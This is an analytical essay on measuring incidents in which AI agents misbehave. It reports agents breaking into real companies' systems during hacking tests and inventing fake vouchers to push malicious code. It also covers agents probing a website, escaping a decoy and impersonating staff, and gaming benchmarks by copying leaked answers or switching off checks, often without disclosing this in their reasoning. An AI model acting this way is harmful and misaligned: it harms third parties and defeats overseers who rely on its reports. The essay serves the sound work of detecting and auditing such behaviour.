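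Incidents that outsiders cannot see also distort the estimate, because OpenAI surely finds visible incidents more easily too, since victims complain and researchers publish. If it were equally good at finding both kinds, the outsiders' list would still be a fair test of its search. Suppose there are 40 incidents, 20 of them visible from outside. The company finds 16 of the visible ones and 4 of the others, for a list of 20. Outsiders find 10 of the visible ones, and 8 of those are on the company's list. The formula gives 25 (20 × 10 / 8) instead of 40. The missing 15 are nearly all incidents that took place inside the company.

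Someone also has to decide which cases appear on both lists. The hospital bed data that OpenAI rated critical came in June from a government statistics site that OpenAI did not name. The break-in at Albanese's portal, which held government health data, was also in June. Transluce found that agents had bypassed anti-bot controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which Reuters describes as a separate matter. The hospital case could be either of these or a third. In the example above, failing to recognise two of the six matches would raise the estimate from 40 to 60.

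In any case, the inputs for the calculation are not public. OpenAI has not published its full list, and the 19 cases on its page are those it had finished preparing for release. When Transluce published its findings, OpenAI replied that "much of the activity" overlapped with cases already at various stages of its review, but it did not give the size of the overlap, which is the quantity *m* in the formula.

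Someone with access to the full list could get one if a second group had compiled its own list without seeing the first. The November agreements give four evaluators, METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, what OpenAI calls "deep access" to its models and internal systems. The tasks OpenAI has described for them cover its models' behaviour, its training runs and its monitoring, but not a check of its incident count. Transluce was one of the few groups that had been finding OpenAI's incidents from the outside, and once its staff have seen the company's records, its findings will no longer be independent of OpenAI's list.

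## One disclosure leads to another: the apparent outbreak of summer 2026

Between 21 July and mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI announced one incident after another. The earliest occurred in January, but the incidents look like an outbreak that began in July when they are listed by date of announcement.

The table below lists the main cases. It draws on the organisations' own accounts and press reports, including the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and leaves out most cases that outsiders found.

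| Incident | Happened | Operator learned of it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | April onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| UK AISI: agents targeting real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI: break-in during an Irregular test | Not published | Late July | 4 August |
| Meta: break-in during an Irregular test | Not published | Late July | 5 August |
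| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Not published | Early September |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| Google: break-ins at three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 23 September |
| OpenAI: sandbox escape by its newest model | 20 September | By 25 September | 25 September |
| Anthropic: false tip to police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |
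| OpenAI: four further cases | June | August or September for three of them | Mid-October |

### The same incidents in two orders

The incidents were disclosed in two bursts. Five of the twelve entries became public in the sixteen days from 21 July to 5 August, and the other seven between early September and mid-October.

When the entries are sorted by occurrence date, the burst at the end of July disappears. One entry dates from January, one from April or later, two from May, two from June, three from July and one from September. OpenAI and Meta have not published dates for the other two. May to July is still the busiest period, but the start is much more gradual. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that Transluce has also found traces of agent activity from 6 March, which would fill part of the gap before April.

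The order in which incidents were disclosed is easily confused with the order in which they happened. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggested that the Google break-ins, from May, might be the earliest of their kind, but Anthropic had already disclosed one from April and another from January. The Associated Press timeline lists UK AISI's incident under 23 October, when Anthropic published its own review of what its model had done, and omits the institute's announcement in August. A reader relying on the timeline alone would date the incident almost three months late, and a count of announcements could include it twice.

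### How each search led to the next

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion through its own monitoring. Its disclosure helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, observes that in both cases the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only when an outside event prompted it to.

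Anthropic, a customer of Irregular, searched its own records and passed its findings to Irregular, which says it had notified all the affected developers by the end of July. OpenAI, Meta and Google therefore learned of old break-ins within days of each other.

The companies disclosed their cases in different ways. OpenAI published its case on 4 August. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a running log of these cases, credits the news site The Information with breaking the story. Google said nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Its Gemini model had guessed passwords to get into one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others.

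Google said the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Anthropic's internal research model had also stopped when it identified a company as real, but Anthropic disclosed that case in July. Because the two companies used different criteria for disclosure, the public count included Anthropic's case but left out Google's three similar ones for seven weeks.

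Irregular said in its mid-August post that it had timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", so a reader at the time could reasonably have thought the list was complete. Google had not yet commented, although by Irregular's later account it had known for about two weeks.

The Hugging Face incident also prompted OpenAI to review agent activity more broadly, the company told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Several of the later entries in the table came from log reviews of this kind.

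Outside researchers started another chain of disclosures. After the report on the German wiki appeared in early September, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents dating from 12 May. In October, the security company Asymmetric Security reported that it had spent 48 hours searching public data and found 55 more websites that OpenAI's agents had probed between March and September (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026)). Finding so many in such a short search suggests that people had done little searching before.

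### Several announcements with one cause

*The evaluations were never sealed* (2026), a post on the one-person blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, counted seven disclosed incidents in hacking tests by 6 August and attributed five of them to Irregular. Adding Anthropic's fourth incident and Google's three break-ins brings Irregular's total to nine out of eleven.

Four developers had break-ins during Irregular's tests largely because all four had hired Irregular, so their announcements are not four independent signs that testing in general had become more dangerous. The cases resemble what epidemiologists call a common-source outbreak, in which many people fall ill from one contaminated supply, such as a well. The number of patients then depends heavily on how many people drank from the well, and it is poor evidence that the disease is spreading elsewhere.

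Some of the victims may also be the same. Irregular says it accidentally used the name of a real domain, and that models from a few of its customers attacked that domain. OpenAI also describes a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. Unless Irregular made this mistake twice, Claude Opus 4.7 and an OpenAI model broke into the same company, and anyone adding up the developers' statements would count that company at least twice.

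A shared contractor explains much less about the other cases in the table. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own research network, and the Medicare and police cases did not involve Irregular.

### An incident that nobody had to search for

UK AISI found its incident without prompting from a developer. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

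On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked at the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They had stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute admits that general security monitoring caught it, since nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

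The agent had invented several people to vouch for its code and tried to persuade one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. When staff reviewed all 122 runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. The institute counts these actions as one incident. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The institute knows of no resulting harm.

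Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, more than 800 times the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 that Irregular gives for its own simulations. Most of the gap comes from differences in test conditions. Every agent in the institute's test had open internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Comparing Irregular's spring tests with the institute's July test would therefore show a large increase that has little to do with change over time.

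The institute has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, so even this case may lead to the discovery of older ones.

### Stimulated reporting: the South Korean thyroid cancers

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by a rise in events. In a closely related effect, more testing produces more cases. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) describes an unusually clear example from South Korea.

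In 1999, the South Korean government began a national screening programme for several common cancers. Thyroid cancer was not among them, but clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as a cheap extra, and many people accepted. By 2011, doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at fifteen times the 1993 rate. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed that year, while fewer than 400 died of the disease. The death rate had barely changed over the period.

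Screening is a much simpler explanation for the fifteenfold rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses than a real increase in the disease. A real increase should have raised deaths too, unless treatment improved by just enough each year to offset it. Ahn and colleagues note that at least a third of adults have tiny thyroid cancers, most of which never cause symptoms, so doctors who scan more people will find more of them almost indefinitely. When a group of Korean doctors campaigned against the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

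The death rate settles the Korean case because it did not depend on how many people had scans. AI incidents have no equally good measure. The nearest would be a count of intrusions that victims noticed without help from a developer's log search. Hugging Face noticed one in July, and an open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code from UK AISI's test in the same month. But the count would be small, because most victims in the table seem to have noticed nothing. Publicity would still affect it, because those who read the news in August probably watched their systems more closely afterwards.

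The comparison is also misleading about harm. Many of the Korean tumours would never have harmed anyone, so finding them often did more damage than leaving them alone. The break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and Google found were intrusions into real companies, and discovering them late did not make them less serious. A harmless tumour is more like a minor incident, such as an agent posting a stray link on a public site, and a thorough search will find a great many of those.

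### Why recent months look quiet

The table contains no incident from August, but it is too early to conclude that August was safe. Anthropic's January break-in took more than seven months to become public, Google's took about four, and the Medicare case took 97 days. With a similar delay, an August incident could have been recorded in a log but not yet public at the end of October.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with any disease that takes time to diagnose and report. They work out from past cases what share had reached the health agency after one month, two months and so on, and then scale up the recent counts:

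*estimated total for a month = cases reported so far ÷ share normally reported by then*

Suppose that 20 incidents happen every month, that all of them eventually become public, and that the delays never change. At the end of October, the counts would look like this.

| Month of occurrence | Public by the end of October | Share normally public by then | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 20 | 100% | 20 |
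| July | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| August | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| September | 5 | 25% | 20 |
| October | 2 | 10% | 20 |

The raw numbers fall by 90% in four months although nothing has changed. Dividing by the normal share removes the false decline.

The correction is unreliable for the newest months. If three October incidents had happened to come to light instead of two, the estimate would be 30 rather than 20. A count of two is statistically compatible with an average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the corrected figure for October could be anywhere from about 2 to 72.

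The correction also assumes that reporting delays have been measured accurately. Researchers who collect them in October can see only delays that have already ended. An August incident that will take six months to come out is missing from their data, so the typical delay seems shorter than it is and the correction is too small. Statisticians can adjust for this, but they can't adjust for incidents that nobody will ever find, because dividing by the reported share adds back only incidents that are reported late.

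### Epoch AI notices within hours

Delays can also change, as a case from October shows. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Another company, Trajectory Labs, was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them not to give up.

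According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian account of the report, about 40 of Trajectory Labs' agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and private test logs on 20 October. Epoch AI noticed during the probing, set up a decoy for the agents to query and opened a channel for them to write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what its agents had done by rereading their transcripts, and told Epoch AI the next morning.

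That is also a retrospective log review, but the records were less than a day old. The two organisations then moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. Epoch AI agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents could reach the internet. Trajectory Labs suspended all such tests on 2 November. Epoch AI says nobody accessed private data. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI has not independently confirmed.

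The target noticed within hours and the operator within a day, whereas Google had taken about two months or more to learn of its break-ins in May, and Anthropic had taken at least six months to find its January case. Detection was faster this time probably in part because the summer's publicity had given everyone in the field a reason to look. It was also faster because the agents, which sent more than three requests a second to a website whose owners study AI, were much harder to overlook than a single message like the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

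When detection gets faster, a correction for reporting delay that relies on older data overestimates the number of incidents. In the invented example, suppose that companies install better monitors in October and half of that month's 20 incidents become public immediately. A statistician still using the old share of 10% would divide 10 by 0.1 and estimate 100 incidents, five times the true number, so the improved monitoring would look like an outbreak.

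### The case that people were only searching harder

Nine of the table's twelve entries consist wholly or mainly of incidents found in reviews of old records after 21 July, which supports the view that the burst came from searching. According to notes on the blog benarent, two OpenAI staff members reported on a slide in an August talk that the investigation had covered more than seven billion agent trajectories (records of what agents did) and used over three million hours of processor time. Nobody has described a search of nearly this size from before July.

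The threshold for publishing also fell. After the first announcements, keeping quiet became riskier because journalists and outside researchers were looking for the next case. A year earlier, the false police tip would probably not have made the news, and Anthropic might not have published it.

On this reading, the testers' mistakes matter more than the models' skill. Mitchell, one of the experts Scientific American interviewed, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it can hide the human decisions behind an incident.

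Even if all this is right, it does not show that the danger was small. At least eleven of the incidents in the table had happened by the end of June 2026, counting each of Google's three break-ins and OpenAI's four further cases separately, and the public had heard of none of them. The searches of July to October showed that the earlier count had been far too low.

### The case that incidents really rose

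The opposing view begins with the models' increased ability to break into computer systems. If a testing company had mistakenly left an internet connection open a few years earlier, it would have mattered less because the models could do less with it. In ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI describes its models as now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. UK AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

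Longer runs add to this, since most of the intrusions in Irregular's tests began after the fiftieth step. Harder tests add to it too. In the set of 989 hacking tasks behind the Hugging Face attack, there were 198 that no model had solved. These made up a fifth of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. As models improve, testers give them harder problems, which creates more situations in which agents look for a way around the rules.

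Growing use of agents could also lead to more incidents even if individual agents behave no differently, as Ezell and colleagues predicted in 2025. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. That argument is weaker for the tests that shared Irregular's faulty set-up, but UK AISI and OpenAI had trouble in their own environments.

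The best evidence for a real increase comes from the wikis. Wikis store edits as they are made, whether or not anyone is looking for AI agents, so a researcher in September could examine April as carefully as May. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the independent researchers' report, says that people had edited the main German wiki only about twenty times in the decade before agents filled it with posts. The first edits on a related test page date from 11 May, and those on Wikipedia's practice pages from 12 May, the day an agent left the first known note on OpenAI's package server. More searching cannot explain why the earlier part of the record is almost empty.

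This is strong evidence about one kind of behaviour at one company, but not about Google or Meta. OpenAI had started training a new experimental model on 7 May, which may or may not be connected. Earlier agents may also have left notes on other sites that nobody has checked.

The total number of incidents can rise without each run becoming riskier. Two newer Claude models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations, but the number of victims can still rise if developers run the newer models enough.

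The burst of announcements is mainly the result of searching, since it is well documented how one disclosure led to the next, and many of the incidents were months old. But the wiki records strongly suggest that something also changed in the spring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That forecast could be correct even if careless set-ups caused every incident in the table.

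### A search that could tell them apart

To find out whether incidents became more frequent, reviewers would have to search comparable samples of runs from successive periods in the same way. They could take tests from each quarter of 2025 and 2026 in which the model was told to attack something and had open internet access, and draw the same number of runs of similar length from each quarter. They would fix the scanner and the definition of an incident beforehand, and hide the dates from whoever judged the flagged cases. They would also plant known examples in each quarter's records to check how reliably the scanner detected them, because a scanner tuned on the summer's incidents might work better on recent models' behaviour than on that of older models.

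The result would be a rate per comparable run. To find how many outsiders were at risk, a reader would have to multiply that rate by the number of such runs developers carried out each quarter.

Detecting a modest increase would take a lot of data. Anthropic's July review found about 4.3 affected runs per 100,000. If that rate doubled, reviewers would need about 23 affected runs in the earlier period and 46 in the later one to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from chance at the usual 5% significance level. To find that many, they would have to search roughly 540,000 comparable runs from each period, nearly four times the total that Anthropic searched in July. They would need more if some runs shared a task.

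Anthropic's search is the nearest thing to such a comparison, since it applied one method to 481 million transcripts. It found no comparable break-in before January 2026, but that would be real evidence of an increase only if the collection contains many similar hacking tests from 2025. Anthropic could show whether it does by publishing how many transcripts came from each month, and in how many of those the model could reach the internet.

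## Cheating and leaked answers found in old benchmark runs

Break-ins are so rare that even a very large search may find only a handful. Cheating on tests is much more common. An agent might look up an answer it was supposed to work out, or disable the checks that its program keeps failing. Few of these cases count as incidents, because most harm only the test score. But a review of about a thousand logs can turn up enough cases to estimate how often cheating happens, and reviewers can also estimate how many cases they missed.

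### A leak in the official code

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts, equal to about a tenth of the runs, using Docent, a Transluce tool that searches logs for any behaviour a researcher describes.

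One of the benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, has the agent act as an airline customer service representative. Its official code includes a ready-made agent whose prompt contains worked examples of the job. When the team read the logs, it found that some of these examples came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and it discarded all of the scores. The scores alone would not have exposed the leak, because a model that has seen test questions in advance looks more capable.

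The discarded runs were still evidence of what the agents did. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. The customer and the money were simulated, but an airline using the agent would want to know about this error.

On AssistantBench, which asks agents to answer questions by searching the web, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the official answer online. In two of the published examples, the agent did not use it. Kirgis and colleagues describe others in which agents copied the answer. The number of cheating cases is therefore eight if finding the answer counts as cheating, and fewer if the agent must also use it.

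Many failures were not the models' fault. Agents ran into a barrier, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in 56% of the tasks they failed on AssistantBench, and in 40% and 44% of those they failed on the science benchmarks CORE-Bench and SciCode. The AssistantBench figure is partly due to its definition of a barrier, which covered runs that ended without a final answer, unless the agent ran out of steps or kept repeating a failed action. Such runs rarely succeed, so barriers appeared in only 2% of successes on AssistantBench. On SciCode, they appeared in 28% of successes, so agents often got past them.

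The researchers checked GPT-5's work by reading samples of the logs it had flagged. Its precision was 87% in a sample of 49 logs from AssistantBench, 100% in 31 from CORE-Bench and 94% in 36 from a third benchmark, which the paper calls SciCode in one place and TAU-bench in another. These results are good, but they cover whether agents broke instructions or double-checked their work and don't measure how accurately GPT-5 identified cheating or barriers. The samples were also small, and 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true precision of about 91%. The team did not measure sensitivity, because looking for missed cases means reading long, unflagged transcripts. The 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

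### Correcting a published score

Anthropic has used log searches to correct scores it had already published. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reported results on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Over the next month, Anthropic ran an improved cheating detector on the old runs and lowered three scores.

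| Test | Runs flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 3 more | Lowered the score | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 3 more | Marked all three wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both BrowseComp scores fell by 0.24 percentage points, or three questions in a test of about 1,250, but Anthropic used a different method for each. If it had marked all eleven answers wrong in the multi-agent version instead of running the questions again, that score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. Running the questions again is fairer, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it. Marking the answers wrong takes less work and gives a conservative score. Anthropic rechecked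 only the best-scoring single-agent set-up, so its other single-agent results may still include leaked answers.

These corrections are too small to change anyone's view of the model, but they show that the original detector missed cases. Anthropic found those cases only by searching the same runs again with a better detector.

### How often agents cheat

CAISI's search of its old evaluation logs produced some of the few published rates of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who led the write-up, report that cheating produced a successful solution in 4.8% of logs from an internal set of tasks about known software flaws. In those cases, agents crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the flaw. The rate was 0.3% on Cybench, where agents searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs.

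SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to cheating because it asks agents to fix real bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 0.1% of CAISI's logs, an agent succeeded by looking up or installing a newer version of the software. In another 0.2%, it switched off checks to pass. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that users of the benchmark found some agents searching the change history included in their project files for information about later versions of the code.

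An average can hide large differences between models. On Cybench, NIST attributes three of the cases to GPT-5, one to OpenAI's o3, and none to the nine other models. At a rate of 0.3%, four cases would come from about 1,100 to 1,600 logs. If GPT-5 had produced an eleventh of those logs, its rate would have been about 2.5%, eight times the average. The number of runs per model varied, so GPT-5's real rate could be higher or lower.

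UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 analysis of hacking tests, reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. UK AISI counted all attempts, while CAISI counted only successful ones, so although UK AISI's result sounds far worse, the two sets of results cannot show whether cheating became more common between 2025 and 2026.

UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, whose work NIST summarises, altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution existed, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be correct, since a capable model has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve honestly.

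Cheating can also turn into an incident. A configuration mistake made one of UK AISI's tests impossible, and the model kept looking for a way around the problem. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have worked against less secure systems.

### Building a scanner

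Reviewers first have to define the behaviour they want to find. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, even if no rule forbids it. UK AISI looks for actions that are outside the task's scope or against its rules. If an agent installs newer software and nothing in its instructions forbids this, it has cheated by CAISI's definition but may not have by UK AISI's.

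The next step is a rubric, a written procedure for deciding each case. Kirgis and colleagues wrote one to find faulty tasks in TAU-bench, in which a good answer received a failing mark. Their scanner could attribute a failure to the test only after checking that the run had failed, that the agent had followed the airline's policy and that it had reasonably done what the customer asked. The scanner also had to cite evidence from the transcript. These specific checks are much easier to apply consistently than a general question about whether the task was fair.

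Scanners built on language models need further precautions. Dubois and colleagues found that theirs sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so they rewrote the prompt to clarify its role. They suggest splitting long transcripts, because models tend to miss material in the middle, and making the scanner quote the passage it relies on. According to NIST, CAISI also gives its scanner the intended solution, which makes shortcuts easier to recognise.

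CAISI has several models read each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. NIST says its results include cases with an average rating of at least 5. Raising that threshold would usually improve precision but lower sensitivity, because the scanner would flag fewer doubtful cases, some of which are real.

People then label a sample of flagged and unflagged logs by hand, preferably without seeing the scanner's results. The sample should exclude any logs used in writing the rubric. Dubois and colleagues labelled a quarter of their data, but say that nobody has settled how large a sample should be. If reviewers switch models, they have to repeat the check.

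### From flagged runs to a rate

Suppose a scanner flags 80 of 1,000 runs for cheating. People read all 80 and confirm 60, so its precision is 75%. They also read a random quarter (230) of the 920 unflagged runs and find ten cases the scanner missed, which suggests about 40 missed cases among all the unflagged runs. The scanner found 60 of roughly 100 true cases, so its sensitivity is about 60%.

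| | Cheating | No cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The same calculation as a formula is

*estimated true cases = flagged runs × precision ÷ sensitivity*

or 80 × 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 100. The estimated rate is 10%, compared with a raw rate of 8%. The raw rate is too low whenever precision exceeds sensitivity, and too high whenever sensitivity exceeds precision. If the two happen to be equal, the false alarms and the missed cases cancel out.

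The estimate is less exact than it looks because it depends on ten cases in a sample. Allowing for chance alone, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70, which still gives a useful range of about 80 to 130 for the total.

In one check of TAU-bench, the raw count was too high. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faulty tasks among the 50 in the airline test, and it flagged 35. The team's own check found 25. GPT-5 had a precision of 66% and a sensitivity of 92%, and 35 × 0.66 ÷ 0.92 is about 25. The formula matches the team's count this closely only because both percentages come from the same 50 tasks. Normally, reviewers would measure the percentages on a sample and apply them to the rest.

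Before the team removed the faulty tasks, the 13 models it tested solved an average of 20.8% of tasks reliably, meaning five times out of five. Afterwards, the average was 40.0%.

The hand labels are open to dispute. A separate team at Amazon judged 24 of the tasks faulty, but Kirgis and colleagues listed only 20 of them. They also made their final labels after the models had produced a first list, which may have influenced the labels and made the models look more accurate.

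Reviewers who compare models need to measure the scanner's sensitivity separately for each one. Suppose that two models each cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs. The first usually writes down what it is doing and the second does not, so a scanner catches 60% of the first model's cheating and 30% of the second's. Without a correction, the first model would appear to cheat twice as often. A developer could then improve its model's apparent record by training it to write less about what it is doing.

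### The argument over routine log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's test results without analyzing the logs. Readers cannot tell from a pass rate whether an agent took a shortcut or would perform as well in real use. In their TAU-bench data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo reliably solved about the same share of tasks, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

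Test designers should build better benchmarks, but someone has to discover a fault before anyone can fix it. The TAU-bench leak was in the benchmark's official code, and SWE-bench Verified was already popular when users noticed agents reading its project history. Both faults left traces in what the agents received or did.

Another reply is that only results matter. This is partly right, since if a programmer at work finds that a newer version already fixes a bug, installing that version is sensible. But companies also want agents to fix bugs that nobody has fixed before. If an agent passes a test by copying an existing fix, its score is poor evidence that it can fix new ones.

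Cost is a more practical concern. An AI model may have to read very long transcripts several times while reviewers improve the rubric, and the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a scanner reads each log only a few times, while an agent must process its growing record at every step, but they do not publish a full cost comparison. Kapoor and colleagues lost $1,000 to the TAU-bench leak, so a sensible compromise may be to scan a few early runs before paying for the rest.

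The scanners also make mistakes, so reviewers have to test them just as they test agents. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still review logs well. Their results support this only in part. GPT-5 missed two of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged twelve others. It was useful for narrowing the search, but a person still had to make the final decision.

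UK AISI found that models often cheated without first mentioning it in their written reasoning. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. UK AISI concludes that neither the reasoning nor a model's own account is reliable enough by itself.

This is a good reason to build scanners around actions, such as opening a page of answers or changing a test file, which appear in the log whether or not the model explains them. But it weakens one part of the case for log analysis. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent might consider deceiving its testers and then answer honestly. Only the agent's reasoning could reveal this, and no scanner would find it if the agent did not write the thought down.

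Several of the paper's contributors work for Transluce, Apollo Research or Meridian Labs, which make log analysis tools, so they have an interest in the practice becoming standard. Their main argument is still sound, because the leaks and faulty tasks are documented and distorted real scores. Checking a sample of logs is reasonable for common faults, but a search for rare and dangerous actions has to cover as many logs as possible.

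### What old logs cannot show

Logs omit some relevant facts. UK AISI did not have full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 determines how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating.

Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a company that runs models for customers, replaced DeepSeek's R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released, but kept the old name. Runs from before and after the change would appear to come from the same model. The researchers also warn that an agent can fail silently when a provider limits its requests, and that the test then records a wrong answer. If the agent did not log the error, a later reviewer could not tell the failure from a lack of ability.

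A reviewer also cannot tell from an old log how the model would have behaved under other conditions. The TAU-bench transcripts contain the leaked examples, but nobody can calculate from the transcripts what each model would have scored without those examples. Anthropic had to rerun the questions behind its eleven flagged BrowseComp answers to learn that eight of the answers did not depend on the leaks.

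The same limit applies to the failures involving crashed browsers and missing files. An agent that lost its browser halfway through might otherwise have finished the task or made a different mistake. Kapoor and colleagues say that finding out would have required saving the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, fixing the fault and replaying the run, which they could not afford.

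A cheating rate also depends on the test conditions. All four of CAISI's Cybench cases required internet access. If CAISI had run the same models offline, it would have found none of them, and the logs would have contained no evidence of what the models would do with a connection.

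## Hospital record review: the same events counted three ways

Since the 1970s, medical researchers have used old records to estimate how often treatment harms hospital patients. They have also searched the same set of records by several methods and compared the totals, which shows how much the count depends on the method.

### New York's hospitals in 1984

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, estimated how often medical care injured patients in New York State in 1984. The study counted an injury as an adverse event if it was caused by treatment rather than illness and either prolonged the patient's stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

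The study covered 30,121 randomly chosen records from 51 hospitals. Nurses and records analysts screened them all and passed about a quarter to doctors. Two doctors independently read each of these and rated their confidence that treatment had caused an injury. An average rating of at least four out of six counted as an adverse event. The researchers estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of admissions, with a 95% range of 3.2% to 4.2%. Across the state, that came to 98,609 adverse events in a year, and 13.6% of them led to death.

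Supervisors screened 1% of the records again, and the researchers used the comparison to estimate that the first screening had a sensitivity of 89%. The researchers also looked for 326 missing records at six hospitals and found 154. The rate of adverse events in these was only 2.5%, so the missing records probably did not involve an unusual amount of harm.

About 43% of the adverse events the researchers counted had happened before the hospital stay under review and were discovered during it. They included these to make up for injuries that happened during the sampled stays but appeared only after the patient went home. This works if rates and delays are steady, because the late discoveries from earlier care then roughly match those still to come from the sampled stays. It would work badly for AI agents, whose numbers and abilities can change within months.

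### One set of patients, three totals

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, used three methods to look for adverse events in 795 random patient records. The patients were adults admitted in October 2004 to three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes.

The first was each hospital's voluntary reporting system, which depends on staff to report what went wrong. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of government measures that software calculates from diagnosis codes recorded at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an independent American organisation, developed for reading patients' charts.

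A trigger is a clue that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or a dose of an antidote. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search a finished chart for triggers. When they find one, they read the surrounding entries to decide whether treatment harmed the patient and how badly. For example, if a patient received a drug that reverses morphine, the reviewer checks whether hospital staff had given too much morphine or the patient had arrived with an overdose. Only the first is an adverse event. A doctor must then review and approve their findings.

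| Method | Adverse events found | Share of harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 0% |
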